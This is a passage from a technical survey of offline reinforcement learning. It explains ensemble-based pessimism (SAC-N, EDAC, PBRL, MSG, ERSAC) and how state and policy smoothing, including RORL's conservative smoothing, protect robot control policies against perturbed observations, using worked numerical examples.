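For three critics with identical gradients, the term equals 3. In two dimensions its lowest possible value is −1.5, which it reaches when the gradients point 120° apart. A small move of length k in any direction from the recorded action then lowers at least one critic's estimate by at least 0.5k, and so lowers the minimum. With η = 0, EDAC is identical to SAC-N.

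An and colleagues also tried a more obvious approach, training the critics to give different values at recorded actions. On the expert Walker2d data, the values either exploded or became far too low. The best of these runs earned a raw return of 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. With a heavily weighted variance term, the critics' standard deviation was 10.6 at recorded actions and 15.1 at random ones, so the penalty barely distinguished between them. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5. EDAC changes how the estimates slope away from the recorded action but lets them agree at the action itself.

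The published experiments used these ensemble sizes:

| Task | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20, but 100 on expert data | 10 |
| Hopper | 500 on random, medium and expert data, 200 on the other grades | 50 |

An and colleagues tuned these settings by trying several values of N and η on each dataset. They kept N fairly constant within each task, so it was sometimes larger than necessary. For example, five critics or fewer were enough for SAC-N on the medium-replay data.

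The diversity term has a large effect on Hopper. With 50 critics, raising its weight η from 0 to 1 increased the normalized score on the medium data from 7.3 to 101.6. On the medium-replay data, η = 1 made no difference, but η = 5 reduced the score from about 101 to 21. On the random data, every nonzero weight tested lowered the score, so the reported EDAC result there uses η = 0, which is equivalent to SAC-N with 50 critics.

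EDAC reduces computing time by less than it reduces the number of critics, because a graphics processor can evaluate many small critics in parallel. On the medium Hopper data, 1,000 training steps took 44.1 seconds with SAC-N's 500 critics and 30.8 seconds with EDAC's 50. Over the full 3 million steps, that is about 37 hours for SAC-N and 26 for EDAC. Memory use fell from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes.

Adding critics does not help every pessimistic method. When An and colleagues increased the number of critics in CQL from 2 to 100, its score on the medium Hopper data fell from 61.9 to 43.7. CQL already has its own penalty, and taking the minimum over a large ensemble may have made it too pessimistic.

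### PBRL: training on actions the dataset lacks

EDAC trains its critics only at recorded actions and relies on their different slopes to separate them elsewhere. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critics on unfamiliar actions directly. Their method, PBRL, measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of the N estimates:

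U(s, a) = √[(1/N) Σ (Q_k(s, a) − Q_mean(s, a))²]

For a recorded transition, critic k has the target

y_k = r + γ [Q̄_k(s′, a′) − β_in U(s′, a′)]

PBRL also draws extra actions â from the current policy at each recorded state s. The dataset has no reward or next state for these actions, so an ordinary Bellman target is impossible. PBRL instead uses the critic's own current estimate with a penalty subtracted:

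y_k = max{0, Q_k(s, â) − β_ood U(s, â)}

Training treats this target as a fixed number and moves the estimate down towards it. Suppose three critics value a sampled action at 150, 160 and 170, with a standard deviation of 8.2. With β_ood = 5, their targets are about 109, 119 and 129. The penalty is the same for all three, so the targets are as far apart as the original estimates, and the next update will push the values down again. Near recorded actions, the critics agree, so the penalty is small, and the recorded transitions keep the values from falling.

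Bai and colleagues use ten critics and ten sampled actions per state. They start β_ood at 5, when the uncertainty estimates are still poor, and reduce it to 0.2 during training. The other weight, β_in, is 0.01, whereas SAC-N with ten critics in effect subtracts 1.56 standard deviations from the value of the next action. PBRL's pessimism must therefore come almost entirely from the sampled actions. Their experiments support this, since PBRL performed poorly without sampled actions and much better with just two per state.

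They tried several replacements for the sampled actions, including a penalty on large network weights, low initial values, and spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change. None performed reasonably well. Setting the target for every sampled action to zero also failed, because the same network represents familiar and unfamiliar actions, and this target pulled the values of recorded actions towards zero as well.

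The right amount of pessimism depended on the data. Among constant values of β_ood, 1.0 worked best on medium datasets, which come from a single policy and cover few actions. On the more varied medium-replay data, 0.1 and 0.01 did well. The declining schedule is a compromise that worked on both. Ensemble size mattered less, with similar final scores for 6, 8 and 10 critics. The policy maximizes the critics' lowest estimate, as in SAC-N.

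Using the standard deviation has a theoretical justification. When states and actions form a finite table, Bai and colleagues show that U(s, a) is roughly proportional to 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the dataset and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, this expression equals 1 for a pair that never occurs, 0.5 for one that occurs 3 times and 0.1 for one that occurs 99 times. A neural network has no such counts, but measurements on Walker2d showed a similar pattern. Uncertainty was lowest at recorded actions, slightly higher when a little noise was added to them, and high at random actions.

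### Are the critics independent?

The formula for the expected minimum treats the N estimates as independent draws. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) object in *Why So Pessimistic?* that critics trained towards a shared target are not independent, and they include the EDAC paper among those that make this mistake.

Suppose two critics estimate the value of the last action in a sequence at 160 and 40. If each critic uses its own estimate in its targets, the disagreement propagates back through the sequence, and their estimates for the first action also differ. With a shared target, both critics are trained on the lower value, 40, so their estimates for the first action agree. The shared target has already lowered the value, but the critics' disagreement at the first action no longer reflects the uncertainty later in the sequence.

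Their main theoretical result is that shared targets can even turn the penalty into a bonus. The analysis assumes extremely wide networks, a fixed policy, and pessimism in the form of the mean minus one standard deviation. Let e be the errors that the critics' random initial weights leave at each next state and action after fitting, and let the matrix B describe how repeated backups spread these errors from one pair to another. The two penalties are:

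- independent targets: the standard deviation of Be
- shared targets: B times the standard deviation of e

A standard deviation is never negative, so independent targets never give a negative penalty. Shared targets can, because lowering a network's output at one pair may raise it at another, which puts negative numbers in B. Suppose an action's value depends on two uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 10 and 20, and B gives them weights of 1 and −0.8. With independent targets, the penalty is √(10² + 16²), or about 19. With shared targets, it is 10 − 16 = −6, which raises the value by 6.

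Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics to see whether this happens outside the theory's special conditions. They discarded cases in which training could diverge. At least one action received a bonus in 221 of the remaining problems. The problems were artificial, with 25 transitions each and 60 numbers describing every state-action pair, so this frequency is weak evidence of how often bonuses occur with real datasets.

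Their alternative, MSG, gives each critic its own target and applies pessimism only when training the policy, which maximizes the mean estimate minus four or eight standard deviations. Some versions also add a penalty similar to CQL's. On the D4RL locomotion tasks with four critics, MSG and a version with a shared minimum performed about equally well. With 64 critics, the shared-minimum version did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance hardly changed.

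The difference was greater on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze by combining parts of recorded routes and receives a reward only at the goal. The versions with shared targets failed completely. On the two datasets with the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, while the published scores for IQL were 39.6 and 47.5. Errors in estimating uncertainty probably matter more here because value must propagate back through many steps from a single reward.

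These results do not contradict SAC-N's success on Hopper with hundreds of critics, because An and colleagues chose N separately for each dataset, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues compared fixed ensemble sizes. The objection does make it harder to interpret SAC-N's minimum as a calibrated lower bound on value. N works more like a hyperparameter that controls pessimism, and a setting that suits one task may fail on another.

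The objection applies fully to EDAC and to RORL, which uses SAC-N's target. It applies less to PBRL, where each critic's target starts from that critic's own estimate and the critics share only the penalty. With β_in at 0.01, this penalty is very small for recorded transitions.

In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, training with 64 independent critics ran at 11% of the speed of training with one. They also tried three more efficient designs in which the critics share most of their weights. These did well on some locomotion tasks but were unreliable on AntMaze. One of the three was a multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network, which produces all N estimates in a single pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a new MIMO design to reduce the computation that ensembles require.

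### Epistemic robustness: uncertainty about several actions together

Another weakness of SAC-N is that it takes the minimum over critics separately for each action. For example, suppose an operator can either run or replace a worn machine, and a policy chooses each option half the time. One critic assigns 80 to running and 40 to replacing, and the other assigns the reverse. SAC-N uses the lower value for each action, so it values the policy at 40. The policy's value is 60 under either critic, because neither critic assigns 40 to both actions.

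Chenreddy and Delage address this problem with epistemic robust soft actor-critic (ERSAC). For each state, ERSAC builds a set of plausible value vectors, with one number per action, and evaluates the policy under the worst vector in the set. They prove that SAC-N is the special case in which the set is a box, so every action can take its lowest value at the same time. The convex hull is a tighter set that contains only weighted averages of the critics' vectors, and it gives 60 in the example.

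Another choice is an ellipsoid, fitted to the mean and covariance of the critics' estimates. The policy's worst-case value is then

mean value of the policy − Υ × standard deviation of the policy's value across critics

where Υ sets the size of the ellipsoid. In the example the critics agree on the policy's value, so the penalty is zero. An ellipsoid that covered 90% of the critics worked better than one that covered them all, probably because it left out extreme estimates.

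The gains were largest when data were scarce. On RiverSwim, a small test problem, the normalized return with ten transitions per state was 47 for SAC-N and 60 for the 90% ellipsoid. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, it was 69 for SAC-N and 97 for the ellipsoid with 1,000 transitions, and 98 and 104, respectively, with 100,000. SAC-N was slightly better in one machine-replacement test, 97 to 95. Another version replaces the ensemble with a single network that produces a different plausible value vector for each random input. It performed about as well on these control tasks with much less computation.

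ERSAC still trains its value estimates towards a shared target, so the independence objection still applies. Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge that, without regularization, all the estimates could converge to the same values and the uncertainty set would shrink to a point. They suggest stopping training early or adding a fixed random component to the estimates. The method also requires a finite list of actions, so it does not apply directly to the D4RL robots, whose actions are continuous torques. "Robust" here means robust to errors in the value estimates, and the policies in these experiments received correct observations.

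### What the penalties leave unconstrained

SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL all penalize unfamiliar actions at states in the dataset. EDAC's diversity term uses gradients with respect to the action, not the state, and PBRL draws its extra actions only at states in the dataset. None of their losses compares the policy's output at a state s with its output at a nearby state ŝ.

SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL therefore share CQL's weakness under false readings. The actions at s and ŝ stay close only because the network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Adding critics or increasing the penalty on their disagreement would not directly strengthen that tendency.

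## Smooth policies and value functions, and why smoothing alone can backfire offline

A policy can be trained directly to keep its outputs at s and ŝ close together. A function is locally smooth at s if its output changes little anywhere in the ball of radius ε around s. A policy's smoothness depends on the largest change in its action distribution over that ball, and a critic's depends on the largest change in Q(s, a) when the state moves within the ball and the action a stays fixed.

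A smooth critic does not guarantee a smooth policy. Suppose a robot about to pass a tree is x metres to the right of the tree's centre. Passing on the right is worth 90 + 10x, and passing on the left is worth 90 − 10x. Moving the robot by 0.1 metres changes each value by only 1, but the best action switches from hard left to hard right at x = 0. The converse also fails, because a policy that outputs the same torque in every state is perfectly smooth even if that torque is worth 100 in one state and 0 in the state beside it.

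Smooth values do limit the loss from a sudden switch in action. If no action's true value changes by more than d between s and ŝ, then the best action for ŝ is at most 2d worse in s than the best action for s, because the misreading can make the right action look worse by up to d and the wrong one look better by up to d. Near the tree, an error of 0.1 metres therefore loses at most 2 in value at any one step.

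### Penalties and noisy copies

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, proposed two smoothing penalties under the name SR²L (Smooth Regularized Reinforcement Learning):

policy penalty = average over s of [max over ŝ in B(s) of D_J(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))]

Q penalty = average over (s, a) of [max over ŝ in B(s) of (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))²]

For a deterministic policy, the squared distance between the two actions replaces D_J. Training adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss. For each state in a batch, the algorithm searches for the worst ŝ with ten gradient steps, then updates the network to shrink the difference at that ŝ. For the policy penalty, this search is the same as an action-difference attack, so the policy trains against that attack.

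The two penalties have very different scales. If a policy's torque is 0.5 at s and 0.8 at the worst ŝ, the penalty is 0.09, whereas if a critic's values at the same two states are 100 and 130, the penalty is 900.

Shen and colleagues tested SR²L online with two standard algorithms. In one of them, they smoothed either the actor or the critic. Smoothing raised the average return when there were no perturbations. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots, it also made the return fall more slowly as random noise or an action-difference attack grew stronger. The tests did not include a critic-guided attack, which could find small changes of action that do a lot of damage.

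A simpler approach is to train on noisy copies of the recorded states. *S4RL* (Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg, 2021) applied this to offline learning. For each transition, it averages the critic's estimates over two noisy copies of s and moves the average towards the Bellman target. It also averages over two noisy copies of s′ when computing the target.

This procedure contains a hidden smoothing penalty. For a fixed target y and a squared error, the expected loss is

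(y − m)² + v/2

where m and v are the mean and variance of the critic's estimates over the noise. Suppose the target is 100 and the critic outputs 80 for half of the possible copies and 120 for the other half. The mean is correct, but the variance is 400, so the expected loss is 200. Training can reduce it only by bringing the estimates together.

SR²L has an adjustable weight and searches for the worst ŝ, whereas random noise rarely points in the worst direction. S4RL also trains the policy only at the recorded states, so any smoothness in the policy has to come from the critic. The tree example shows that a smooth critic does not guarantee a smooth policy.

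Sinha and colleagues added seven kinds of state alteration to CQL and tested them on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets with true observations. The average score rose from 50.0 to 60.6 with Gaussian noise and to 61.6 with small changes chosen using the critic's gradient. It fell to 45.3 when they set one randomly chosen number in the observation to zero, and to 47.7 when they swapped two similar numbers, such as two joint angles. Smoothing can therefore improve ordinary offline performance, provided the altered state still describes nearly the same situation.

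The noise also has to be very small. The standard setting was a standard deviation of 0.0003. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, CQL succeeded 77% of the time without noise, 84% with the standard setting, 80% at 0.001 and 53% at 0.01. Noise of 0.01 made CQL worse on four of the five arm tasks.

Sinha and colleagues explain that a noisy copy of a state keeps the recorded reward even if the true reward there is different, and an offline agent cannot visit the altered state to find out.

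### From a small error to a small loss

The argument for smoothing as a defence is that the sensor error is small, so a smooth policy changes its action only slightly, and the return therefore falls only slightly. Each of these three steps can fail when the right action changes abruptly.

In this example, a robot is driving at full speed towards a cliff edge and has to stop before it. The state is its distance from the edge, and the action ranges from +1 (full drive) to −1 (full brake). At 1 metre or more, the robot can drive on for one more time step and still stop. If it is any closer, only full braking will stop it in time. A safe stop earns about 100, with a small deduction for lost time, and a fall earns 0. The distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres.

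The radius ε measures an error relative to the spread of the data, which need not reflect the error's consequences. For a sensor that usually reports distances of many metres, an error of five centimetres is small, but it matters when the true distance is 0.98 metres and a reading of 1.02 makes the difference between braking and driving on.

The best policy for true observations jumps from +1 to −1 at 1 metre. A smoothing penalty turns this jump into a ramp. If the action may change by at most 0.1 over 5 centimetres, the ramp must be at least 1 metre long. A ramp centred on the jump starts at 1.5 metres and ends at 0.5, so the robot is still coasting at 1 metre and falls even with a perfect sensor.

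If the ramp instead starts at 2.05 metres and ends at 1.05, the robot brakes fully at every reading it could receive within 1 metre of the edge. This policy is slightly slower but safe under every permitted error. The two ramps are equally steep, so the penalty is the same for both, and training can reliably select the safe one only if the value estimates are accurate.

A small change in the action may also greatly reduce the return. At 0.98 metres, braking at 90% instead of 100% sends the robot over the edge. Zhang and colleagues' bound still holds, because the total variation distance between the two brake settings is 1, the maximum. A smoothing penalty on the size of the change in action gives no such guarantee.

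Shen and colleagues limit their argument to smooth environments, where a small change in state does not drastically change the best action. They argue that simulated robots qualify because their motion follows physical laws. This is reasonable for a robot in mid-stride, but less so for one about to fall.

### High values beyond the edge of the data

Online training could correct a badly placed ramp, because after a few falls the critic would value driving on at 0.98 metres at 0.

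Suppose instead that the robot has to learn from old logs, in which an automatic brake took over at 1 metre and recorded nothing. The logs include driving at full speed at 1.02 metres, which the critic correctly values at 100, but no state closer to the edge. The Q penalty compares this recorded state with perturbed states up to 5 centimetres away, including 0.98 metres. Let q be the value of driving on at 1.02 metres and q̂ its value at 0.98. The critic's loss for this pair is

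(100 − q)² + λ(q − q̂)²

No recorded transition provides a target for q̂, so the loss is lowest when both values are 100, however small the weight λ. The correct value of q̂ is 0, but the penalty raises it to 100, the value of a safe state.

The policy penalty causes a similar error by pulling the action at 0.98 metres towards the recorded action of driving on. The inflated value never enters a Bellman target directly, because the targets use only recorded next states. It can still affect the targets, because the same network weights produce the values of nearby recorded states. A critic that assigns 100 to driving on at 0.98 metres also does not push the policy towards braking early.

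Yang and colleagues' central objection to using SR²L offline is that smoothing can cause further overestimation at the boundary of the data and lead the agent into unsafe areas. Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about penalties that rely on synthetic states in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*.

An alternative uses only recorded states. For two consecutive steps in the data, it trains the policy so that its output changes by about a′ − a, the change in the recorded actions, when the state moves from s to s′. If an operator braked sharply at 1 metre, the policy learns the sharp change instead of flattening it. However, this constrains the policy only in the direction the recorded robot moved, and an attacker can perturb the state in any other direction.

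### Smoothing added to four offline methods

Yang and colleagues tested the objection by adding smoothing to existing offline methods and attacking the resulting policies. All the datasets were of medium grade:

| Method | Addition | Robot | Effect on attacked scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | smoothing | Walker2d | clear gain, especially at larger radii (up to 0.15) |
| EDAC | policy and Q smoothing | Walker2d | slight gain at radii of 0.2 to 0.3, marked loss overall |
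| IQL | policy and Q smoothing | Walker2d, Hopper | slight gain |
| IQL | policy and Q smoothing | HalfCheetah | little effect |
| PBRL | S4RL | Walker2d | slight gain |
| PBRL | S4RL | HalfCheetah | little effect |

The CQL result is good evidence for smoothing. Besides measuring returns, Yang and colleagues sampled 2,560 transitions at each of several radii and plotted the critic's values at the attacked states. Plain CQL's values moved further from their original curve as the radius grew, while the smoothed critic's values changed less abruptly.

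Several differences between the tests may explain why CQL gained so much more than the other methods. Plain CQL lost much of its return even under small perturbations, so it had more room to improve. EDAC was more robust to begin with, scoring 68.3 under the sampled action-difference attack. The CQL comparison also stopped at a radius of 0.15, whereas the attacks on the other methods went up to 0.3.

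Yang and colleagues also smoothed CQL and EDAC differently. For CQL, they used their own conservative version of the Q penalty, which is designed to penalize a value that is too high at ŝ more than one that is too low. For EDAC, they weighted both errors equally, so the penalty did not counteract the overestimation. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because they also used the unequal weights for IQL, which still gained little.

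Smoothing may also interfere with EDAC's uncertainty estimate. Suppose ten critics all estimate the value of a recorded action at about 100 at s, but their estimates for the same action at an unsupported ŝ range from 20 to 180. The Q penalty pulls each critic's estimate at ŝ towards its own estimate at s. All ten then output about 100 at ŝ, and the spread that should have lowered the value disappears. Yang and colleagues give a more general explanation, which is that EDAC with smoothing lacks an explicit penalty on unsupported state-action pairs.

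The EDAC experiment used one dataset and four training seeds, and it took its settings from EDAC and RORL without tuning them for the combination. Better settings might have reduced the loss. The result shows that smoothing can make an offline method less robust, but not how often this happens.

IQL's results without attacks were also mixed. On the AntMaze tasks, smoothing raised its average score from 63.0 to 64.0. Scores rose by 1.8 to 4.8 points on the four datasets with small and medium mazes, but fell on the two with the largest maze, from 39.6 to 38.3 and from 47.5 to 40.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that similar values at neighbouring states help information about a rare reward spread. The same effect could also spread a wrong value, though they did not test whether this caused the losses in the largest maze.

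### Staying between recorded neighbours

A method can reduce the risk of overestimation by creating new states only where the dataset has states close by. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, do this by blending neighbouring transitions. One version of their method takes the neighbour s̃ from the steps just before and after s, and the other searches the whole dataset for the nearest state. The new state is

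s* = s + α(s̃ − s)

The method draws α at random between 0 and the distance from s to s̃, with an upper limit that starts at 0.2 and shrinks during training. If the two states differ by at most 0.1 in every dimension, α is at most 0.1, and the new state lies within 0.01 of s. The method uses the same α to blend the two actions, rewards and next states, so unlike S4RL, it adjusts the reward along with the state. Half of each training batch consists of blended transitions.

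Gao and colleagues bound the error that blending introduces into the transitions, and the bound grows with the distance between the original and blended samples. They assume that transitions change smoothly with the state and action. Near the cliff, two close neighbours could lie on opposite sides of the 1-metre mark, and blending them would mix driving with braking.

The blending worked well when data were scarce. Gao and colleagues trained ANQ, an offline method with four critics, on a tenth of the data from each of 12 locomotion datasets. Its total score was 530 without augmentation, about 620 with either version of the blending and 525 with S4RL's Gaussian noise. The comparison probably understates how well S4RL works, because Gao and colleagues set the noise to 0.1, more than 300 times the value Sinha and colleagues used. With all the data and no augmentation, ANQ's total was 850.

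The gains against wrong observations were much smaller. On the full medium-expert HalfCheetah data, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced IQL's score from 86.8 to 42.0. With blending from the whole dataset, the score fell from 88.3 to 43.0.

Gao and colleagues also attacked these IQL policies with perturbations of at most 0.025 per dimension. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every number in the observation in the harmful direction given by the gradient. Iterative FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat such steps. When the attacker used the gradients of the policy under attack, the scores were:

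| Attack | IQL | Blending with neighbours in time | Blending with nearest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.3 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| PGD, 15 steps | 50.2 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| PGD, 30 steps | 41.1 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Iterative FGSM, 15 steps | 6.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Iterative FGSM, 30 steps | 3.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Blending improved every score, but the PGD gains were smaller than the standard deviations of the results. The largest gain, 6.2 points, raised the policy's score to only 12.4.

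Staying close to the data probably makes the method less useful as a defence. Its blended states lie on short lines between recorded ones, while an attacker can shift every number in the observation in whichever direction does the most harm. Many attacked states are therefore ones the policy was not trained near. To prepare for them, a method has to train on perturbed states outside the data and keep their values low when the nearby recorded state has a high value.

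## Conservative smoothing: how RORL trains a policy

RORL starts from SAC-N with ten critics and adds three terms to the losses. One keeps each critic's values similar between a recorded state and the perturbed states around it, another lowers values at perturbed states where the critics disagree, and the last keeps the policy's actions similar. Yang and colleagues call the combination conservative smoothing. A training step runs as follows:

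1. Draw a batch of 256 transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset.
2. Compute the SAC-N target for each recorded pair (s, a).
3. Draw perturbed states ŝ around each s, and compare each critic's value for (ŝ, a) with its value for (s, a).
4. At each perturbed state, draw an action â from the current policy and measure how far the critics disagree about (ŝ, â).
5. Update all ten critics on the weighted sum of the three losses.
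6. Update the policy so that it chooses actions of high estimated value and changes little between s and ŝ.

For the walking robot, s might be a knee angle of 28° and ŝ a knee angle of 30°. The action a is the torque in the log, and â is the torque the current policy would choose at 30°.

### The recorded pair and the smoothing loss

For the recorded pair, all ten critics share one target y, which, as in SAC-N, is based on the lowest of their values for the policy's next action. Critic i's loss is the squared error (y − Q_i(s, a))². If the target is 101, a critic that outputs 100 has a loss of 1.

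The smoothing loss keeps the recorded action and moves only the state. Let

δ = Q_i(ŝ, a) − Q_i(s, a)

so that δ is positive when the critic values the action more highly at the perturbed state. Then

L_smooth = max over ŝ in B(s, ε_Q) of [(1 − τ) δ₊² + τ δ₋²]

where δ₊ is δ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, δ₋ is δ if it is negative and 0 otherwise, and ε_Q is the radius for this loss. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a drop in value counts compared with a rise. At τ = 0.5 both count equally, which gives half the Q penalty of SR²L. RORL uses τ = 0.2, so a rise counts four times as much as a drop of the same size.

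Yang and colleagues justify the unequal weights by arguing that a value that is too high at ŝ can lead the policy to an unsupported state, whereas one that is too low does little harm offline. They leave the policy's own action out of this loss because, near the data, they want the policy to stay close to the recorded actions.

Suppose a critic gives the recorded pair a value of 100, and the search finds two perturbed states where the same action has values of 104 and 94. The outcome depends on τ:

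| τ | Loss at 104 | Loss at 94 | State that the search picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 4² = 12.8 | 0.2 × 6² = 7.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 18 | 94 |
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 94 |

At τ = 0.2, the search picks 104, although 94 is further from 100, because upward deviations carry more weight. It picks a drop only if the drop is more than twice as large as the largest rise. With equal weights, it would pick 94, and training would then raise a low estimate at a state the dataset may not support.

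Setting τ to 0 performed poorly in unperturbed tests on the medium Walker2d data, even though training would then never raise a value at ŝ. Yang and colleagues explain that too small a τ can make the critics overestimate the recorded pairs. Judging from the formula, this may happen because the loss depends only on the difference between two estimates, so training can shrink it by lowering the value at ŝ from 104 or by raising the value at s from 100. With τ = 0, a value at ŝ below the value at s adds nothing to the smoothing loss, which can therefore only push recorded values up. Those values then enter the Bellman targets of earlier transitions.

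Large values of τ also worked poorly: at 0.5 or 1, the clean score was lower than with no Q smoothing. The choice of τ mattered less under attack, where 0.2 scored slightly higher than 0, 0.5 and 1 on four of the five attacks.

The unequal weights alone cannot make a critic cautious, because for any τ between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when the values at s and ŝ are equal. In the cliff example, the critic correctly assigns a value of 100 to driving on at 1.02 metres. If it extrapolates a value of 160 at 0.98 metres, smoothing pulls that down towards 100, but the true value is 0. If it extrapolates 20, smoothing pulls that up towards 100, though more weakly. RORL needs the penalty on disagreement to bring a value below that of the recorded neighbour.

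### The penalty on disagreement

The penalty uses perturbed states together with the actions that the current policy chooses there. As in PBRL, the uncertainty u(ŝ, â) is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and each critic's target is its own current estimate minus a multiple of u:

target_i = Q_i(ŝ, â) − λ u(ŝ, â)

L_ood = average over ŝ in B(s, ε_ood) and â from π(·|ŝ) of (target_i − Q_i(ŝ, â))²

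The subscript "ood" stands for "out of distribution", and ε_ood is the radius for this loss. PBRL draws unfamiliar actions only at recorded states, whereas RORL also perturbs those states. RORL's λ plays the same role as PBRL's β_ood, but RORL uses β_ood for a separate weight on the whole loss.

Suppose a critic's estimate for â in a perturbed state is 104, and the ten critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 5. With λ = 1, the target is 99 and the loss is 25. With λ = 2 the target is 94, and with λ = 0.1 it is 103.5. If all ten estimates were equal, the target would equal the estimate, and the loss would leave it unchanged.

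The target falls with the estimate, so the next update lowers the estimate again. PBRL stops this decline at zero, but RORL's formula sets no lower limit. On most datasets, Yang and colleagues instead reduce λ during training. They want a strong penalty early on, but keeping it too strong could make all the values negative.

The RORL paper also tests a simpler target with no λ, the lowest of the ten critics' estimates. It did about as well on the medium-expert Hopper data. But it left values far too high on the random Walker2d data and made them too low on the medium Hopper and Walker2d data. With this target, the only way to adjust the penalty is to change the number of critics, and ten did not suit every dataset.

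The complete loss for critic i is

(y − Q_i(s, a))² + β_Q L_smooth + β_ood L_ood

Yang and colleagues set β_Q to 0.0001 throughout. In their attack experiments on Walker2d, β_ood is 0.5 and λ starts at 1. With those settings, the examples above contribute:

| Pair | Comparison | Loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, a) | estimate 100, target 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (ŝ, a) | 104 at ŝ, 100 at s | 12.8 | 0.0001 | 0.00128 |
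| (ŝ, â) | estimate 104, target 99 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

Early in training, the penalty dominates and Q smoothing has almost no effect. The value at ŝ would have to rise by 12,500 before the smoothing loss pushed it down as hard as a Bellman error of 1 pushes a recorded value. The smoothing loss can still have some effect over millions of steps, since no recorded transition determines the value of (ŝ, a).

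The tiny weight may be necessary, because strong Q smoothing could erase the disagreement that the penalty depends on, as it may have done in EDAC. This is a guess, since Yang and colleagues did not test larger values of β_Q in RORL.

### The policy loss

The policy minimizes the following average over the recorded states:

−min over j of Q_j(s, a) + α log π(a|s) + β_P × max over ŝ in B(s, ε_P) of D_J(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

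with a drawn from π(·|s). The first two parts are SAC-N's policy loss. The last part is the policy penalty of SR²L, with radius ε_P and weight β_P. Its D_J, known as the Jeffreys divergence, is the measure that the action-difference attack maximizes.

The policy's training objective balances smoothness against estimated value. If a torque's mean shifts by 0.3 between s and ŝ and its standard deviation is also 0.3, D_J is 0.5. With β_P = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, so the shift improves the objective whenever it raises estimated value by more than 0.05.

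The trade-off is harsher at the cliff edge. If a policy with a standard deviation of 0.1 switches from full drive to full brake, its action shifts by 20 standard deviations, so D_J is 200. The penalty is 20 for β_P = 0.1 and 200 for β_P = 1. Braking in time is worth about 100, which outweighs the penalty at β_P = 0.1, but at β_P = 1 the objective favours blurring the switch. Yang and colleagues tried both weights on the benchmark and chose 0.1 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 1 for Walker2d.

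When a sensor reads 30° for a leg at 28°, the policy applies the torque for 30°, which gives the pair (s, â). None of the critics' losses covers this pair. The penalty applies to (ŝ, â), where the leg really is at 30°. Policy smoothing is the term that deals with the misreading directly, because it keeps â close to the torque the policy would have chosen at 28°, and the critics evaluate that torque at 28°.

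The penalty affects the policy indirectly, because the policy loss uses the critics' values only at recorded states. The same network produces the values at s and ŝ, and the two states are so close that lowering the value of a torque at ŝ tends to lower its value at s. The penalty also matters when an earlier error has already moved the robot to a state slightly off the data, because the knee is then actually at 30°.

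### Radii and other settings

The three radii do different jobs, and Yang and colleagues chose them separately. They also used different settings for tests with true observations and for tests under attack:

| Setting | What it controls | Clean benchmark | Attacks on Walker2d, medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε_Q | how far to smooth the critics | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.03 |
| ε_P | how far to smooth the policy | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.07 |
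| ε_ood | how far from the data to apply the penalty | 0.01, or unused | 0.03 |
| β_Q | weight of Q smoothing | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| β_P | weight of policy smoothing | 0.1 or 1 | 0.5 |
| β_ood | weight of the penalty | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.5 |
| λ | standard deviations to subtract | starts at 0.1 to 5 where used | falls from 1 to 0.1 |
| τ | weight of drops in value compared with rises | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| n | perturbed states per recorded state | 10 or 20 | 20 |

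RORL's published clean and attacked scores therefore come from different policies. A user who trains with the larger radii for more protection cannot assume that the policy will match the clean scores published for the smaller radii.

The attacks also go well beyond the training radii. On Walker2d, training uses errors of up to 0.07, while the attacks use errors of up to 0.3. In the 17-dimensional state space, a ball of radius 0.07 has only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the volume of a ball of radius 0.3. Any robustness at 0.3 has to come from how the networks generalize beyond the region where the smoothing terms apply.

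The suitable smoothing radius depends on the robot. In the attack experiments, both smoothing radii for Hopper were at most 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the Walker2d policy. Hopper may need to react more sharply to small changes of angle because it balances on a single leg, though Yang and colleagues do not give a reason for the difference.

### Searching for the worst perturbed state

RORL approximates the maximum in each smoothing term by drawing n random states from the ball and keeping the one with the largest loss. The penalty on disagreement instead uses all n perturbed states, with one action from the policy at each.

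More samples made the policy more robust but slowed training. Even with n = 1, RORL beat ten-critic SAC-N by a large margin on the medium Walker2d data. Because a single random draw involves no search for an adversarial state, much of the benefit must come from training on randomly perturbed states.

Averaging the smoothing losses over the n states takes as much computation as using the largest loss. Yang and colleagues compared the two on Walker2d. The policy trained with the maximum was more conservative under small perturbations and performed better under large ones, so they kept the maximum.

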